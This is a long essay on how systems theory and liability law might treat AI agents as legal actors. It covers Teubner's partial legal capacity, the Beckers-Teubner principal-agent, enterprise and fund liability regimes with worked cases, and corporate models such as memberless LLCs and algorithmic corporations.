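Latour imagined new actors joining a single collective after a public debate about whether to admit them. Teubner thinks no such single collective exists. People in politics, law, science and the economy use different criteria and admit different actors. Social movements are powerful in politics but have no rights, duties or liability of their own in law. Labour unions were in the same position at the start of the twentieth century, when corporations already had full legal personality. Some economists deny that firms are actors, although courts grant firms constitutional rights.

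Teubner therefore expected electronic agents to become actors in some social systems but not others. In 2007 he thought they might succeed in some markets and perhaps in courtrooms, but would probably fail to enter politics, let alone morality and religion. Lawyers could also give them a carefully limited legal status, as his later liability proposals do.

If social systems create actors, an AI agent can be an actor in one system and not in another. A bank might treat an agent as a trading partner while a court treats it as equipment belonging to the bank's customer. Neither is mistaken about the facts, because they are deciding different things.

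### What stands behind the mask

Teubner denies that a legislator can turn anything at all into an actor, even though people create actors by attributing actions to them. He links the Latin word *persona*, a mask, to *personare*, to sound through. For him, a legal person is a mask made by lawyers, but something outside the law has to sound through it. Langford explains that Teubner regards the legal person as a "real fiction". It is an artefact of legal communication, yet it connects the law to processes that the law does not control, such as human thoughts. Systems theorists call a lasting connection of this kind structural coupling.

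A fine shows how the coupling works. The court that imposes it treats the company only as a name with rights and duties, but the money comes out of a real budget, and the managers may respond by changing how they work. When the judges in Autun summoned the rats, they treated real animals as legal persons, but the summons could not change what the animals did. Attributing the damage to the rats also did nothing for the people who had lost their barley.

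Legislators can decide what counts as an actor, but not whether treating it as one will have any effect. With an AI agent, that depends on what someone is trying to achieve. In the supplier case, the supplier could send the agent proof of solvency, and the agent might correct its message within minutes. Addressing the agent can work for this purpose because the agent can respond. But a judgment for €400,000 has to reach someone who can pay and who can change the agent.

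According to Langford, Teubner accepts in a forthcoming chapter that legal rules cannot affect a digital entity as they affect human beings, which is a large concession about deterrence. In Teubner's terms, the law and the technology "irritate" each other, and it becomes complicated to say what it would mean for a digital legal person to obey a rule.

It is also unclear where the actor begins and ends. Thousands of businesses may use the same model. The wholesaler has its own version, with its own instructions and stored records, and may be running several copies at once. Traders can talk about "the wholesaler's agent" without deciding whether they mean the model, the wholesaler's version or a single copy, but a court imposing a duty has to decide. Luhmann's first condition explains why this is easier with companies, whose registers, accounts and minutes supply a self-description that others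 can consult. An AI agent can describe itself whenever someone asks, but the description may change from one conversation to the next and does not necessarily bind what the agent does later, so someone would have to create a stable identity for it.

### Symbols, meaning and language models

Luhmann died long before people could converse with language models, so his view that artificial intelligence handles symbols but not meaning should be reexamined. He defined meaning as a selection from a range of possibilities by a system that keeps the unchosen ones in view. In *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) ask whether language models do anything like this.

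*Treating AI Agents as Legal Actors: Systems Theory, Attribution and Accountability* distinguishes language models from traditional software. A programmer specifies the steps of traditional software, the machine could not have done otherwise, and users regard a surprising result as a malfunction, as they would if a clock showed the wrong time. A language model is different because it learns from an enormous record of human communication. People could have written other things, and the model would then have produced other answers. The model therefore absorbs choices that society has already made.

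Zönnchen and colleagues also reject two popular arguments against language models. The first is that a model cannot mean anything because it has no access to the real world. In Luhmann's theory, no system has direct access to the world, and human minds also construct their picture of it from their own operations, so lack of direct access cannot distinguish machines from people. The second is that models merely parrot their training data. Researchers have found that a model trained on sequences of board game moves forms an internal representation of the board, which is more than repeating text.

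They nevertheless conclude that language models do not make meaning, because they lack what Luhmann called re-entry, a system's capacity to use the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations. A scientist with a puzzling result can ask whether it comes from the world or from her method, and change the method. A model can write the same question, but on their account it does so because the words are a plausible continuation of the text. They doubt that language models will ever achieve re-entry, but do not rule it out.

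This conclusion is harder to apply to AI agents that check their own work. Suppose the purchasing agent rereads its notes, finds that it confused two companies with similar names, and changes how it searches court notices. From the outside, it appears to have distinguished a fact about the world from a fault in its own procedure. Zönnchen and colleagues could reply that the check is just more text, produced in the same way as the error. But no one can observe re-entry in a human mind either, and they do not say what behaviour would show that a machine had it. Luhmann's claim about meaning has not been refuted, but it has become a poor reason for keeping machines out of communication, and Zönnchen and colleagues themselves think machines have joined it.

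The sociologist Elena Esposito tries to avoid the question of whether machines understand. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Esposito, 2025) points out that communication, as Luhmann defines it, does not require the participants to share a thought. Readers of an article use the text to form their own thoughts, which differ from reader to reader, rather than receiving the author's. An algorithm can therefore take part in communication if its contributions help people produce information that matters to them, whether or not it understands anything.

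Esposito (2026) argues in *Answer engines and other communication partners* that people communicate *through* a search engine with whoever wrote the pages it finds, but *with* a language model itself, because in many cases no human had formulated its answer. People also attribute errors differently. When a search engine gives a bad answer, they blame the source or the person who typed the query, but when a language model gives one, they say that it hallucinated.

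Esposito is not entirely consistent about whether language models understand. She first says that nobody can currently settle the question, since nobody knows what understanding is and there may be non-human kinds. Later in the same article, she writes as if it were settled that they do not. Her main argument holds either way, because it requires only that communication can succeed without understanding.

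Esposito is also more cautious than Teubner about what kind of partner a machine is. She says it is "not an alter-ego", because double contingency in the strict sense requires two conscious participants, and that interaction with a machine involves only "virtual" contingency. Zönnchen and colleagues adopt this idea and compare the model to a mirror that reflects people's own unpredictability. For Teubner, double contingency requires only that the human presume the machine could have chosen differently.

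This disagreement matters little to someone harmed by an agent's message. Esposito focuses on the people whose contributions shape an answer, including those who wrote the training data, those who fine-tuned the model and the user who wrote the prompt, but none of them wrote that the supplier was insolvent. Rezaev and Tregubova (2024) make a more important criticism. They regard Esposito's work as the most successful application of Luhmann in communication studies, but argue that her concepts make it hard to see how humans and algorithms differ. Those differences matter to a court because sanctions that would affect a human clerk do not affect an AI agent.

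### From social actor to legal actor

Even if traders everywhere treat AI agents as actors, it does not follow that the law should. On Teubner's account, people in each social system can set their own criteria for what counts as an actor. An AI agent can therefore negotiate thousands of contracts without becoming a legal person, just as a mass movement can bring down a government without becoming one.

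Some writers accept only the social claim. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Its examples are systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade in financial markets. The paper explicitly bases this description on how the systems function and does not attribute personhood to them. It calls for checks and balances between the four kinds of actor.

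The social claim also needs more care than it usually gets. The traders who cancelled their orders in the supplier case were conversing with an AI agent, but they probably believed the message because it came from a wholesaler that might know something about the supplier. They treated the agent as their conversation partner and the wholesaler as the party vouching for what it said. If the law follows social attribution, this supports holding the wholesaler responsible for the message as its own. The tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* similarly refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separate from the airline.

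Teubner also makes an argument from consistency, which does not depend on what traders believe. German jurists commonly insist that when a software agent makes a contract, only its human principal has made the declaration. Some say that giving the software any legal status would violate human dignity. Teubner replies that anyone who objects to delegating decisions to algorithms should ban the practice, rather than permit it and pretend that nobody delegated anything.

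Teubner is right that treating the insolvency message as the wholesaler's own is a pretence, but a legal actor is a fiction too, even on his own account. The choice between these fictions should therefore depend on their effects. Treating the message as the wholesaler's own might give the supplier as good a claim as treating it as the agent's wrongful act, for which the wholesaler must answer. To establish that the second fiction is better, Teubner has to show that the first leaves victims without a remedy or fails to make companies careful, which systems theory alone cannot do.

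In his 2007 lecture, Teubner warns that recognising electronic agents as legal actors creates "aggressive new action centers" against which society must defend itself, whereas legal rights for animals would protect the animals from human society. He mentions trading programs that reacted automatically to events and threatened to cause a stock market crash. He ends by asking whether transactions run by electronic agents can be brought back under human control.

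Langford interprets Teubner's later work as an answer to this warning. He compares the law to an immune system, which has to take in something dangerous to protect against it. Lawyers would give an AI agent legal status mainly to attach liability to it. That status need not be a reward or include rights against human beings.

Recognition also strengthens whoever receives it, which creates a difficulty. Teubner reports Luhmann's suggestion that organisations gain considerable advantages in dealing with the outside world once people treat them as persons, and adds that legal personality gives them more control over their surroundings. AI agents and the companies that run them could benefit in the same way. If the agent's status means that it can commit a wrong for which the wholesaler must compensate the supplier, that status serves the defensive purpose Teubner has in mind. If it instead allows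 the wholesaler to reply that the agent acted alone, the supplier is left with a claim against an agent that has no money.

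## Partial legal capacity and three liability regimes

In a 2018 article, Teubner proposed a legal status under which an AI agent could commit a wrong but not own anything. He and the Maastricht jurist Anna Beckers then worked out liability rules in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021), which they revised heavily for a German edition, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024). Beckers and Teubner's *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023) states the rules most compactly.

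The proposal starts from three risks, which Teubner sets out in *Digital Personhood?*, his short summary of the 2018 article. Software may make decisions that its user could not predict. A human and a program may work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. When many systems interact, it may be impossible to tell which of them acted. Teubner gives the software a different legal status in each situation, but never makes it a full legal person.

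### Partial legal capacity

Teubner applies to software that acts on its own a status that German lawyers call *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An entity with this status can do only certain things in law. The standard example is a company that is not yet registered. It can buy desks and hire staff, but it cannot do anything that legally requires registration.

Teubner wants an AI agent to have the legal capacity to conclude contracts on behalf of its principal and to breach a duty, so that the principal has to answer for the breach.

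In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer explains why a lawyer might prefer partial legal capacity to full personhood, which he calls a "humanization trap". Western lawyers presume that a person has the usual rights, so if AI systems were full persons, anyone who wanted to deny them constitutional rights or employment protection would have to justify each exclusion. With partial capacity, a system starts with no rights, and whoever wants to add one must show that the system needs it for its function. Schirmer thinks that AI systems are, for now, "sophisticated servants". A trading algorithm trades for the account of whoever deploys it, so it may need the capacity to make contracts, but it doesn't need paid holidays. Schirmer claims only that partial capacity gains time, not that it is the best possible solution.

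His main example, the unregistered company, is an awkward model for a status that is supposed to stop short of personhood. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, points out that such a company is an entity in the making. So is an unborn child, to which German courts have also applied partial legal capacity. Each has this capacity because people expect it to become a full person before long. A homeowners' association, another of Mocanu's examples, is a better model because it is not on its way to becoming anything else.

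Mocanu also notes that jurists defined partial legal capacity in the 1930s and that it then served to disenfranchise Jews. This history suggests that partial capacity is a matter of morality, at least for human beings, although Schirmer writes that, unlike legal personality, it is not. A legislator who can grant individual capacities can also withhold them.

Mocanu thinks an entity with partial capacity may already be a legal person, only with fewer rights and duties. She prefers to speak of a gradient, because removing any single right does not turn a person into a thing, and because it matters which rights an entity has as well as how many. If she is right, Schirmer has not avoided personhood, but he may still have avoided the trap. That depends on who has to justify what, which a statute could settle by listing an AI agent's capacities. Mocanu would also want each system's purpose formally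 recorded, perhaps in a register, to prevent abuse.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Under Teubner's criterion, software would have partial legal capacity only if someone has delegated a decision under uncertainty to it. Software meets this criterion when it pursues goals of its own and makes decisions that nobody can predict. A stock program that reorders olive oil whenever fewer than 50 crates remain would be a tool, because it only reacts to a stimulus in a fixed way. The wholesaler's agent, which decides whom to buy from and what to tell other traders, would have partial legal capacity.

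Judges have already had to consider this distinction. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore reversed trades made by computer programs, and the legal question was whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake. A program knows nothing in the ordinary sense, so the trial judge, who called the system "largely deterministic", looked at what its programmer had been thinking when he wrote it. The exchange lost, and a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the result, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) notes that the trial judge's reasoning leaves room for a different answer when a system operates independently of its programmers. Teubner's criterion is meant for such systems.

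The distinction can produce odd results. Suppose two wholesalers send the same false message about the same supplier, one through an AI agent and the other through an old-fashioned program with a bug that careful testing did not reveal. Only the AI agent can breach a duty, so only the first wholesaler has to pay. Yet Beckers and Teubner insist on technology neutrality, the principle that the law should not burden one technology more heavily than another that does the same job. They would presumably answer that the risks differ, because a fixed program carries out its user's decision while an agent makes its own. That difference is real, but it matters little to the supplier, who is harmed by the same message in either case.

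### The three regimes

Beckers and Teubner take their categories from computer scientists, who distinguish how machines behave individually, together with humans, and in large interacting groups. They think an algorithm's legal status depends on how people use it and what they have come to expect of it, as well as on the technology, so the same model could be a tool in one office and an agent in another.

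| Regime | Situation | Status of the algorithm | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability | An algorithm makes a wrongful decision in a task that someone delegated to it | An agent with partial legal capacity | The user alone |
| Enterprise liability | Humans and algorithms reach a wrongful decision together, and nobody can divide it between them | A member, or "node", of a network | Usually the producer first, then the other participants by share |
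| Fund liability | Interconnected algorithms cause harm together | Part of a risk pool, with no capacity of its own | An industry fund |

A court would consider principal-agent liability first, enterprise liability only if that did not apply, and the fund only if neither applied.

### The K1 robo-adviser

Principal-agent liability has five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
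2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain.
4. The act breaches a duty of care, either under a contract or in tort, the law of civil wrongs.
5. The act causes the damage.

Only the user is then liable under this regime, as principal. Strict liability often covers only injury and property damage, but here the victim can claim whatever contract and tort law ordinarily allow, which may include purely financial loss.

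Beckers and Teubner apply the rule to a real dispute, which Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) describes in detail. In 2017 the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan met Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris was about to offer a fund run by a supercomputer called K1. The computer searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict the prices of American share futures. Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own money and the rest borrowed.

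On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of futures that would gain value if the S&P 500 share index rose. The index fell when new figures showed unexpectedly high inflation. The fall triggered a stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses, and the fund lost $20.5 million, although the index recovered within hours.

Beckers and Teubner treat the stop-loss order as K1's own unlawful decision. If Costa had a contract to manage Li's portfolio and delegated his duties to K1, he would have to pay for K1's breach.

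But it is far from clear that K1 made this decision. Li says Costa told him that K1 would work out a suitable stop-loss each day, while Costa says he told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company built the software, said that K1 was not designed to decide on stop-losses. If Costa and Mattes are right, the wrongful decision in this example was a human one.

The lawsuit was also more conventional than the example suggests. Tyndaris sued Li's investment company for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and the company counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. A claim for misrepresentation depends on what a human said about the machine, so it can succeed whatever the machine's legal status. The parties also disputed whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager would. The High Court in London was due to hear the case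 in mid-2020 unless the parties settled, and there seems to be no published judgment on who was right.

So Beckers and Teubner exaggerate when they write that current law provides for no liability in any of their three cases. Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that nobody is liable for a machine's failure if the humans involved fulfilled their duties. Even this has exceptions, because a contract can promise a particular result and not merely care, and some duties are "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that whoever owes a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI, even if using the AI was not negligent. An investment manager probably owes no such duty. If Tyndaris had been honest and careful and had promised no particular result, Li would probably have had to bear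 the loss, and the new rule would matter in such a case.

### The Panama Papers

In 2016 an international consortium of journalists published the Panama Papers, an investigation of offshore companies based on millions of leaked documents. The journalists used software to sort the documents and select relevant ones. Beckers and Teubner imagine that the investigation accused people who had done nothing wrong. In their scenario, the software worked as intended, the journalists checked its selections diligently, and nobody can say where the error arose.

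Under enterprise liability, the victim has to show that humans and machines cooperated, that they reached an unlawful decision, and that their work was too closely intertwined to attribute the decision to one or the other. This liability applies only if no individual's action can be connected with the damage, but the victim still has to prove that the joint decision caused the damage.

A court would attribute the decision to the human-machine association as a whole. The association has no assets, so the people and companies behind it would pay, including producers, programmers, traders and the humans working in it. The victim would normally sue the producer, as the hub of the network. The producer could then recover part of the money from the others according to their "network shares", which depend on how much they benefit from and control the network. In the newspaper case, Beckers and Teubner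 think the hub could be either the news organisation or the company that produced the algorithm.

Teubner's 2018 proposal was more radical because it made the association itself the party to contracts. He and Beckers now prefer to treat the algorithm as a node in a network, though they say the association could be given its own rights and duties in the future.

They compare network shares with market shares. García-Micó, who reviewed the book, traces market-share liability to American cases in the 1980s over diethylstilbestrol, a drug prescribed during pregnancy. Victims often could not prove which manufacturer's pills had harmed them, so the manufacturers paid in proportion to their sales. But sales are much easier to measure than control over a network, and there is no obvious way to weigh control against benefit. Also, every drug company had sold a harmful product, whereas everyone in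 the invented case did their job properly.

That last difference also limits what existing law can do about causation. English courts sometimes relax the usual test when several parties have each breached a duty and together caused a single harm. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not do so for AI. This would help someone harmed by several companies only if those companies had been careless.

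However, people whom a newspaper falsely accuses can already sue for defamation under English law, and they do not have to prove that the publisher was careless. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) explains that the operator or publisher of an AI system could be liable for defamatory content that seriously harms someone's reputation, though it adds that no court has yet tested this for language models. The Taskforce would count anyone who participated in or authorised the publication as a publisher, and thinks people are more likely to qualify if they reviewed the AI's output by hand, as the journalists in the example did.

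The newspaper might have a defence. English law protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest, and American law protects the press more strongly. These defences exist so that journalists can investigate powerful people without being ruined by an honest mistake. If enterprise liability overrode them, it would discourage investigations like the Panama Papers. Beckers and Teubner could reply that a publication with a valid defence is not unlawful, so their regime would not apply to it. In that case, the regime would add little to this example beyond letting the claimant sue a second company.

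### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Beckers and Teubner describe how the US authorities pursued Navinder Sarao, whom they call "Saro", a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. He placed large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, to mislead other traders and their algorithms about where prices were heading. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 an American judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

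It is still unclear how much Sarao contributed to the crash. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention him and focused on a large investor's automated programme to sell $4.1 billion of futures. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash but think high-frequency trading algorithms caused most of the damage. Firms had programmed these algorithms in similar ways, so the algorithms reinforced one another's actions, and they traded too fast for humans to step in.

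For cases like this, Beckers and Teubner propose a fund modelled on the American Superfund, which deals with environmental damage. Victims could claim if neither of the other regimes applied, if a breach of duty was attributable to the interconnected decisions of algorithms, and if those decisions together caused the damage. A public agency would run the fund and decide the claims. Companies would pay in advance according to their market share, perhaps through a small fee for access to the market. After a disaster, the agency could demand more from those best able to solve the problem. It could also order them to slow their systems down, undo the harm or, as a last resort, shut a system down. The power to order changes matters because a fee based on market share gives companies little reason to be careful.

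Of the three examples, this one best supports the claim that existing law fails victims. Exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades, but prosecuting Sarao did little for the many other investors who had sold at low prices.

The fund might not help the victims either. Beckers and Teubner present the crash as a case where each algorithm acts correctly and the harm comes from their combination. Yet they would compensate victims only if the networked algorithms had broken the law, because they do not want the fund to pay for ordinary market losses. If no individual algorithm broke a rule, it is hard to see which rule they broke together. A regulator could write rules for the market as a whole, such as a limit on how far automated trading may move a price within a minute, but such rules would have to exist before the fund could pay anyone.

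Scale is also a problem because trading algorithms operate across borders. García-Micó reports that the book favours a worldwide legal instrument administered nationally, but acknowledges that this would take a lot of international cooperation. Its fallback is for the European Union to act first and hope that other jurisdictions adopt its standard.

### The supplier's €400,000

In the supplier case, the wholesaler delegated its purchasing to the agent, and the task required the agent to decide what to write to other traders. Nobody foresaw the false message that made the supplier lose its orders. Assume the supplier can prove a loss of €400,000, although a court would normally award only the lost profit, not the full price of the orders. Under principal-agent liability, the wholesaler would owe the whole sum, and the supplier could claim nothing from the developer or the software firm.

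This assumes that the message breached a duty to the supplier. Beckers and Teubner allow compensation for financial loss only on the ordinary principles of contract and tort, and the supplier has no contract with the wholesaler. In Germany, the supplier could rely on section 824 of the Civil Code, which covers false statements of fact that endanger someone's credit, if the speaker should have known they were untrue. With partial legal capacity, the agent could count as the speaker, and a judge could then ask whether the agent itself should have known, instead of looking for a careless human.

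In England, the supplier might not need it. Saying that a solvent company is insolvent can be defamatory, and the supplier could argue that the wholesaler authorised the statement by putting the agent in charge of its correspondence.

The foreseeability condition makes sense only if it refers to the particular decision and not to the general kind of error. Otherwise, a known failure rate would make the wrongful act "foreseeable", the regime would no longer apply, and victims would be worse off when companies tested their agents well.

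Enterprise liability does not fit the original facts, because the agent wrote and sent the message alone. Suppose instead that a purchasing clerk and the agent had been revising each other's notes on suppliers. One of them confused the supplier with an insolvent company that has a similar name, and nobody can tell which of them made the mistake. Assume network shares of 60% for the developer, 25% for the software firm, 15% for the wholesaler and zero for the clerk.

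The developer, as the hub, would first pay the supplier €400,000. It could then recover €100,000 from the software firm and €60,000 from the wholesaler, and would bear the remaining €240,000 itself. If the software firm were bankrupt, the developer would lose that €100,000 too, but the supplier would still have its money. However, Beckers and Teubner also write that all participants are liable according to their share, and that one company pays first only if it coordinates the network through contracts. Without such a company, the supplier would have to pursue all three, and would itself lose the €100,000 if the software firm were bankrupt.

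The wholesaler's bill falls from €400,000 to €60,000 if nobody can tell its clerk's actions from the agent's, so it has a reason to keep poor records. A larger network share for the wholesaler would weaken this incentive but not remove it. A court could counter it by holding missing records against the company that should have kept them.

### Should the user pay alone?

Some scholars object that principal-agent liability puts all the risk on the user, even though the producer designed the algorithm and may still be updating it. Beckers and Teubner reply that each party should be liable for the risk it has taken on. The user takes on the risk of delegating a task to an algorithm. The producer is responsible for the risks of programming, manufacturing and monitoring the algorithm, and victims can still bring product liability claims against the producer.

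European laws on employers rest on a similar idea. *Vicarious Liability* (Wicke, 2012) explains that employers can do more by using helpers and must in return accept liability for the added risk to others. Employers can also insure themselves and pass the cost on to their customers.

This justifies making the wholesaler pay, since it saves on wages and can buy insurance. It is less convincing for a retired teacher whose AI agent, while selling her furniture, tells buyers that a rival seller is a fraud. She has no customers to pass the cost on to. The argument also weakens when a single flaw in a model causes errors by thousands of users' agents. Only the developer can correct the flaw, but it has a financial reason to do so only if users can recover their losses from it or switch to a competitor.

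Beckers and Teubner oppose general strict liability for operators partly because an operator does not always create the risk that causes the harm. Much the same objection applies to their own rule when a problem in the model causes the harm.

Still, the rule helps victims in practice, because the supplier knows who sent the message but may not know who built the agent. The supplier can sue the wholesaler, which can bargain with the software firm over who ultimately bears such losses. The teacher cannot bargain with anyone, so a legislator might reasonably limit the rule to businesses.

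### Who chooses the regime?

A judge would usually have to choose between the regimes after the harm happened. Beckers and Teubner think that courts themselves could also grant algorithms partial capacity, as they have done for some human associations. The fund, however, would require political and administrative decisions.

They prefer three regimes to one because they think no single rule would suit every risk. Making each algorithm a legal person, for example, would not help a victim of the flash crash, who would still have to find the responsible algorithm among many. They also reject separate rules for each product, such as lawnmowers or surgical robots, because legislators would then act on whatever was politically prominent, and might protect the victims of cars with strict liability but not hospital patients.

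Beckers and Teubner's categories are hard to apply. García-Micó, who thinks their rules strike a good balance between compensation, innovation and prevention, gives Google's autocomplete as an example of interconnected algorithms, so the fund would pay for any harm autocomplete caused. Beckers and Teubner give it as an example of a digital assistant, so the user or operator would pay. Opposing lawyers will probably disagree about how to classify AI agents too.

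The flash crash is difficult to classify too. Beckers and Teubner write in a footnote that a case belongs under one of the other two regimes if legal analysis identifies human involvement, and Sarao was plainly involved. Beckers and Teubner treat his spoofing as an external trigger and the algorithms' interaction as the immediate cause. That view is reasonable, but a lawyer defending the fund would argue the opposite. An AI agent that occasionally consults an employee and passes work to agents run by other companies could fall under any of the three regimes.

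### When does an algorithm act wrongfully?

Beckers and Teubner think strict liability would go too far in the K1 case, because Costa would have to pay for every financial loss K1 caused, even if K1 had done nothing unlawful. Their rule therefore differs from strict liability mainly in requiring that the algorithm breach a duty of care. They do not define the standard of care for an algorithm, but they list formulating one among the tasks of liability law.

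Their own example is difficult to assess without a standard. They call K1's stop-loss unlawful but do not say what a lawful one would have been. Li's lawyers argued that the 1.4% threshold was "crude and inappropriate", pointing out that the market rebounded within hours. Nobody could have known this when the order went through, and if the index had kept falling, the same stop-loss would have looked prudent.

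A judge could ask what a careful human would have done in the algorithm's place. In the supplier case, a careful clerk would have checked that the court notice named the right company, so the agent acted wrongfully. This standard has the advantage of leaving the supplier no worse off than if the wholesaler had kept its human clerks. The standard is less useful for a system like K1, which gauged the mood of the market from more news and social media than any human could read.

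The judge could instead compare the agent with other agents. Suppose that clerks send one damaging falsehood in every 20,000 messages, that the wholesaler's agent sends one in every 100,000, and that no rival product does better. If the judge looks at the agent's overall record, the agent has met the standard and the supplier gets nothing.

Negligence law normally looks at the particular act, so a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for an operation she performs carelessly. Under principal-agent liability, the judge likewise only has to decide whether the agent's message fell short of what other traders were entitled to expect from the wholesaler's correspondence. The surgeon could have paid more attention that day, whereas the agent was working as well as anyone could have built it to work, but that difference is relevant only to blame, and this kind of liability doesn't require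 anyone to blame the agent.

For ordinary business messages, then, the human standard seems better. It would make the wholesaler liable for many of its agent's mistakes, though not for all the harm the agent causes. If the court itself had published a notice naming the wrong company, a careful clerk would have believed it too, and the supplier would have no claim against the wholesaler.

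## The corporate model: AI entities with their own assets

Under Beckers and Teubner's rules, an AI agent can commit a wrong but never owns anything, so the wholesaler in the supplier case pays the whole €400,000. A legislator could instead make the agent a legal person with its own bank account. If the account held €50,000, the supplier would collect only that amount, and the wholesaler would lose only what it had paid in. Company law already allows businesses to divide their risks this way, so supporters of AI entities usually begin with the corporation.

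### What personhood does for a company

Suppose the wholesaler is a company with three shareholders, and the company owns its warehouse and inventory. If one shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the warehouse or inventory, which remain available to the company's own creditors. Limited liability also protects the shareholders, because the company's creditors cannot take their houses if the company fails to pay its debts.

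The company continues to exist when a shareholder dies or sells their shares. It makes contracts and fights lawsuits in its own name, so the supplier can sue one defendant instead of three.

A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules for treating their acts as its own. The board's decisions count as the company's, officers have authority to sign for it, and it is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a corporation can be responsible even when nobody knows which employee committed the wrong.

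A legislature can grant some of these things without the others. In England, businesses could become companies by registration from 1844, but their shareholders could not get limited liability until 1855. Between those dates, a registered company could own property and be sued, while its shareholders remained liable for its debts. An AI entity could work the same way, holding its own assets and being open to lawsuits while its owner remained liable for its debts.

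### No officers and no money

Like a company, an AI entity could easily have separate assets, continuity and the ability to sue, but a company's people are harder to replicate. The first three features require little more than a register and a bank willing to open an account.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that the analogy with corporations fails here because a court can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to humans. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) notes that a corporation has shareholders, directors and officers who owe legal duties. When a court fines a company, the directors may lose their jobs, and in serious cases a judge can ban them from running companies or send them to prison. If an AI system did the directors' work, there would be no directors to face these consequences.

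The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a similar objection in 2017. They argued that a court can impose other sanctions, from an apology to prison, on a human wrongdoer who has no money. These sanctions would be useless or unsatisfying against a machine, so it would in effect be unaccountable once its money ran out. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, still opposes the idea.

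An AI agent's account might be empty from the start, because the agent has no money unless someone supplies it. Chesterman imagines a self-driving car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which would be an "empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

AI entities differ less from ordinary companies than these critics suggest. Many companies have one shareholder, no staff and very little money, and the people they harm already face the problem that Chesterman describes. If an AI entity also has a human owner, whether it improves accountability depends largely on how much that owner stands to lose.

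### A company with no members

AI-run companies may not need a new statute. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that existing American law already makes them possible through the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of business whose members can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. The route has four steps:

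1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. She transfers the system and some money to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The second step matters most because it gives a program's output legal effect even though the program has no legal status. Courts enforce agreements, and an agreement can say that the company will buy 100 crates of olive oil whenever the program produces a certain output. Häusermann, who considers the idea under Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, calls the result de facto legal personhood.

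The fourth step is the most doubtful. American statutes commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days, so the route works only where the operating agreement can override that rule. Bayern (2019) doubts that the absence of members matters much, because an LLC could have thousands of members who may act only unanimously, and in practice they would have no more power over the software than no members at all. American states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a single permissive state might be enough for such companies to operate across the country.

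No court seems to have ruled on a company that nobody owns. Some critics expect judges to find a way to block the scheme, perhaps because they fear a robot takeover or think the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern's reply in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) rests on a reading of the statutes, and a judge faced with such a company and an injured claimant might read them differently.

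Statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which their participants govern through software. Arbel and colleagues think a company managed by AI would be a modest step from these statutes. Their own proposal requires a human owner, which avoids the problem of an agent with nobody behind it.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans listed in a public register would own. (Delaware currently requires a corporation's directors to be human.) The owner gives an AI manager a cryptographic key, a secret code for signing on the company's behalf in a way others can verify. The manager can then issue more limited credentials to other AI systems, so that one copy may spend up to $100 and another may only read files.

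Anything an AI system did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act. The company could not argue that a subordinate system had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the subordinate. This would be simpler for someone dealing with an A-corp than the rules on human officers, because she would check a signature instead of finding out who appointed whom.

Unsigned conduct is more of a problem. Arbel and colleagues write that, without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Suppose the wholesaler's agent signs its orders but sends the false insolvency message from an ordinary email account. The supplier would have a registered defendant, but that defendant could deny having sent the message. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use credentials whenever they act in public, and require businesses to check them. That would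 discourage unsigned messages, but the attribution rule would also have to cover any that agents still sent.

A-corps are meant to influence the AI systems as well as their owners. Whatever its goal, an agent needs money and computing power, and a company that pays damages has less of both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect capable AI managers to avoid unlawful harm and to give control only to systems that share their goals. Companies with poor managers would run out of money and disappear. The argument requires an AI system to behave as though it were pursuing a goal, but not to feel fear or want anything.

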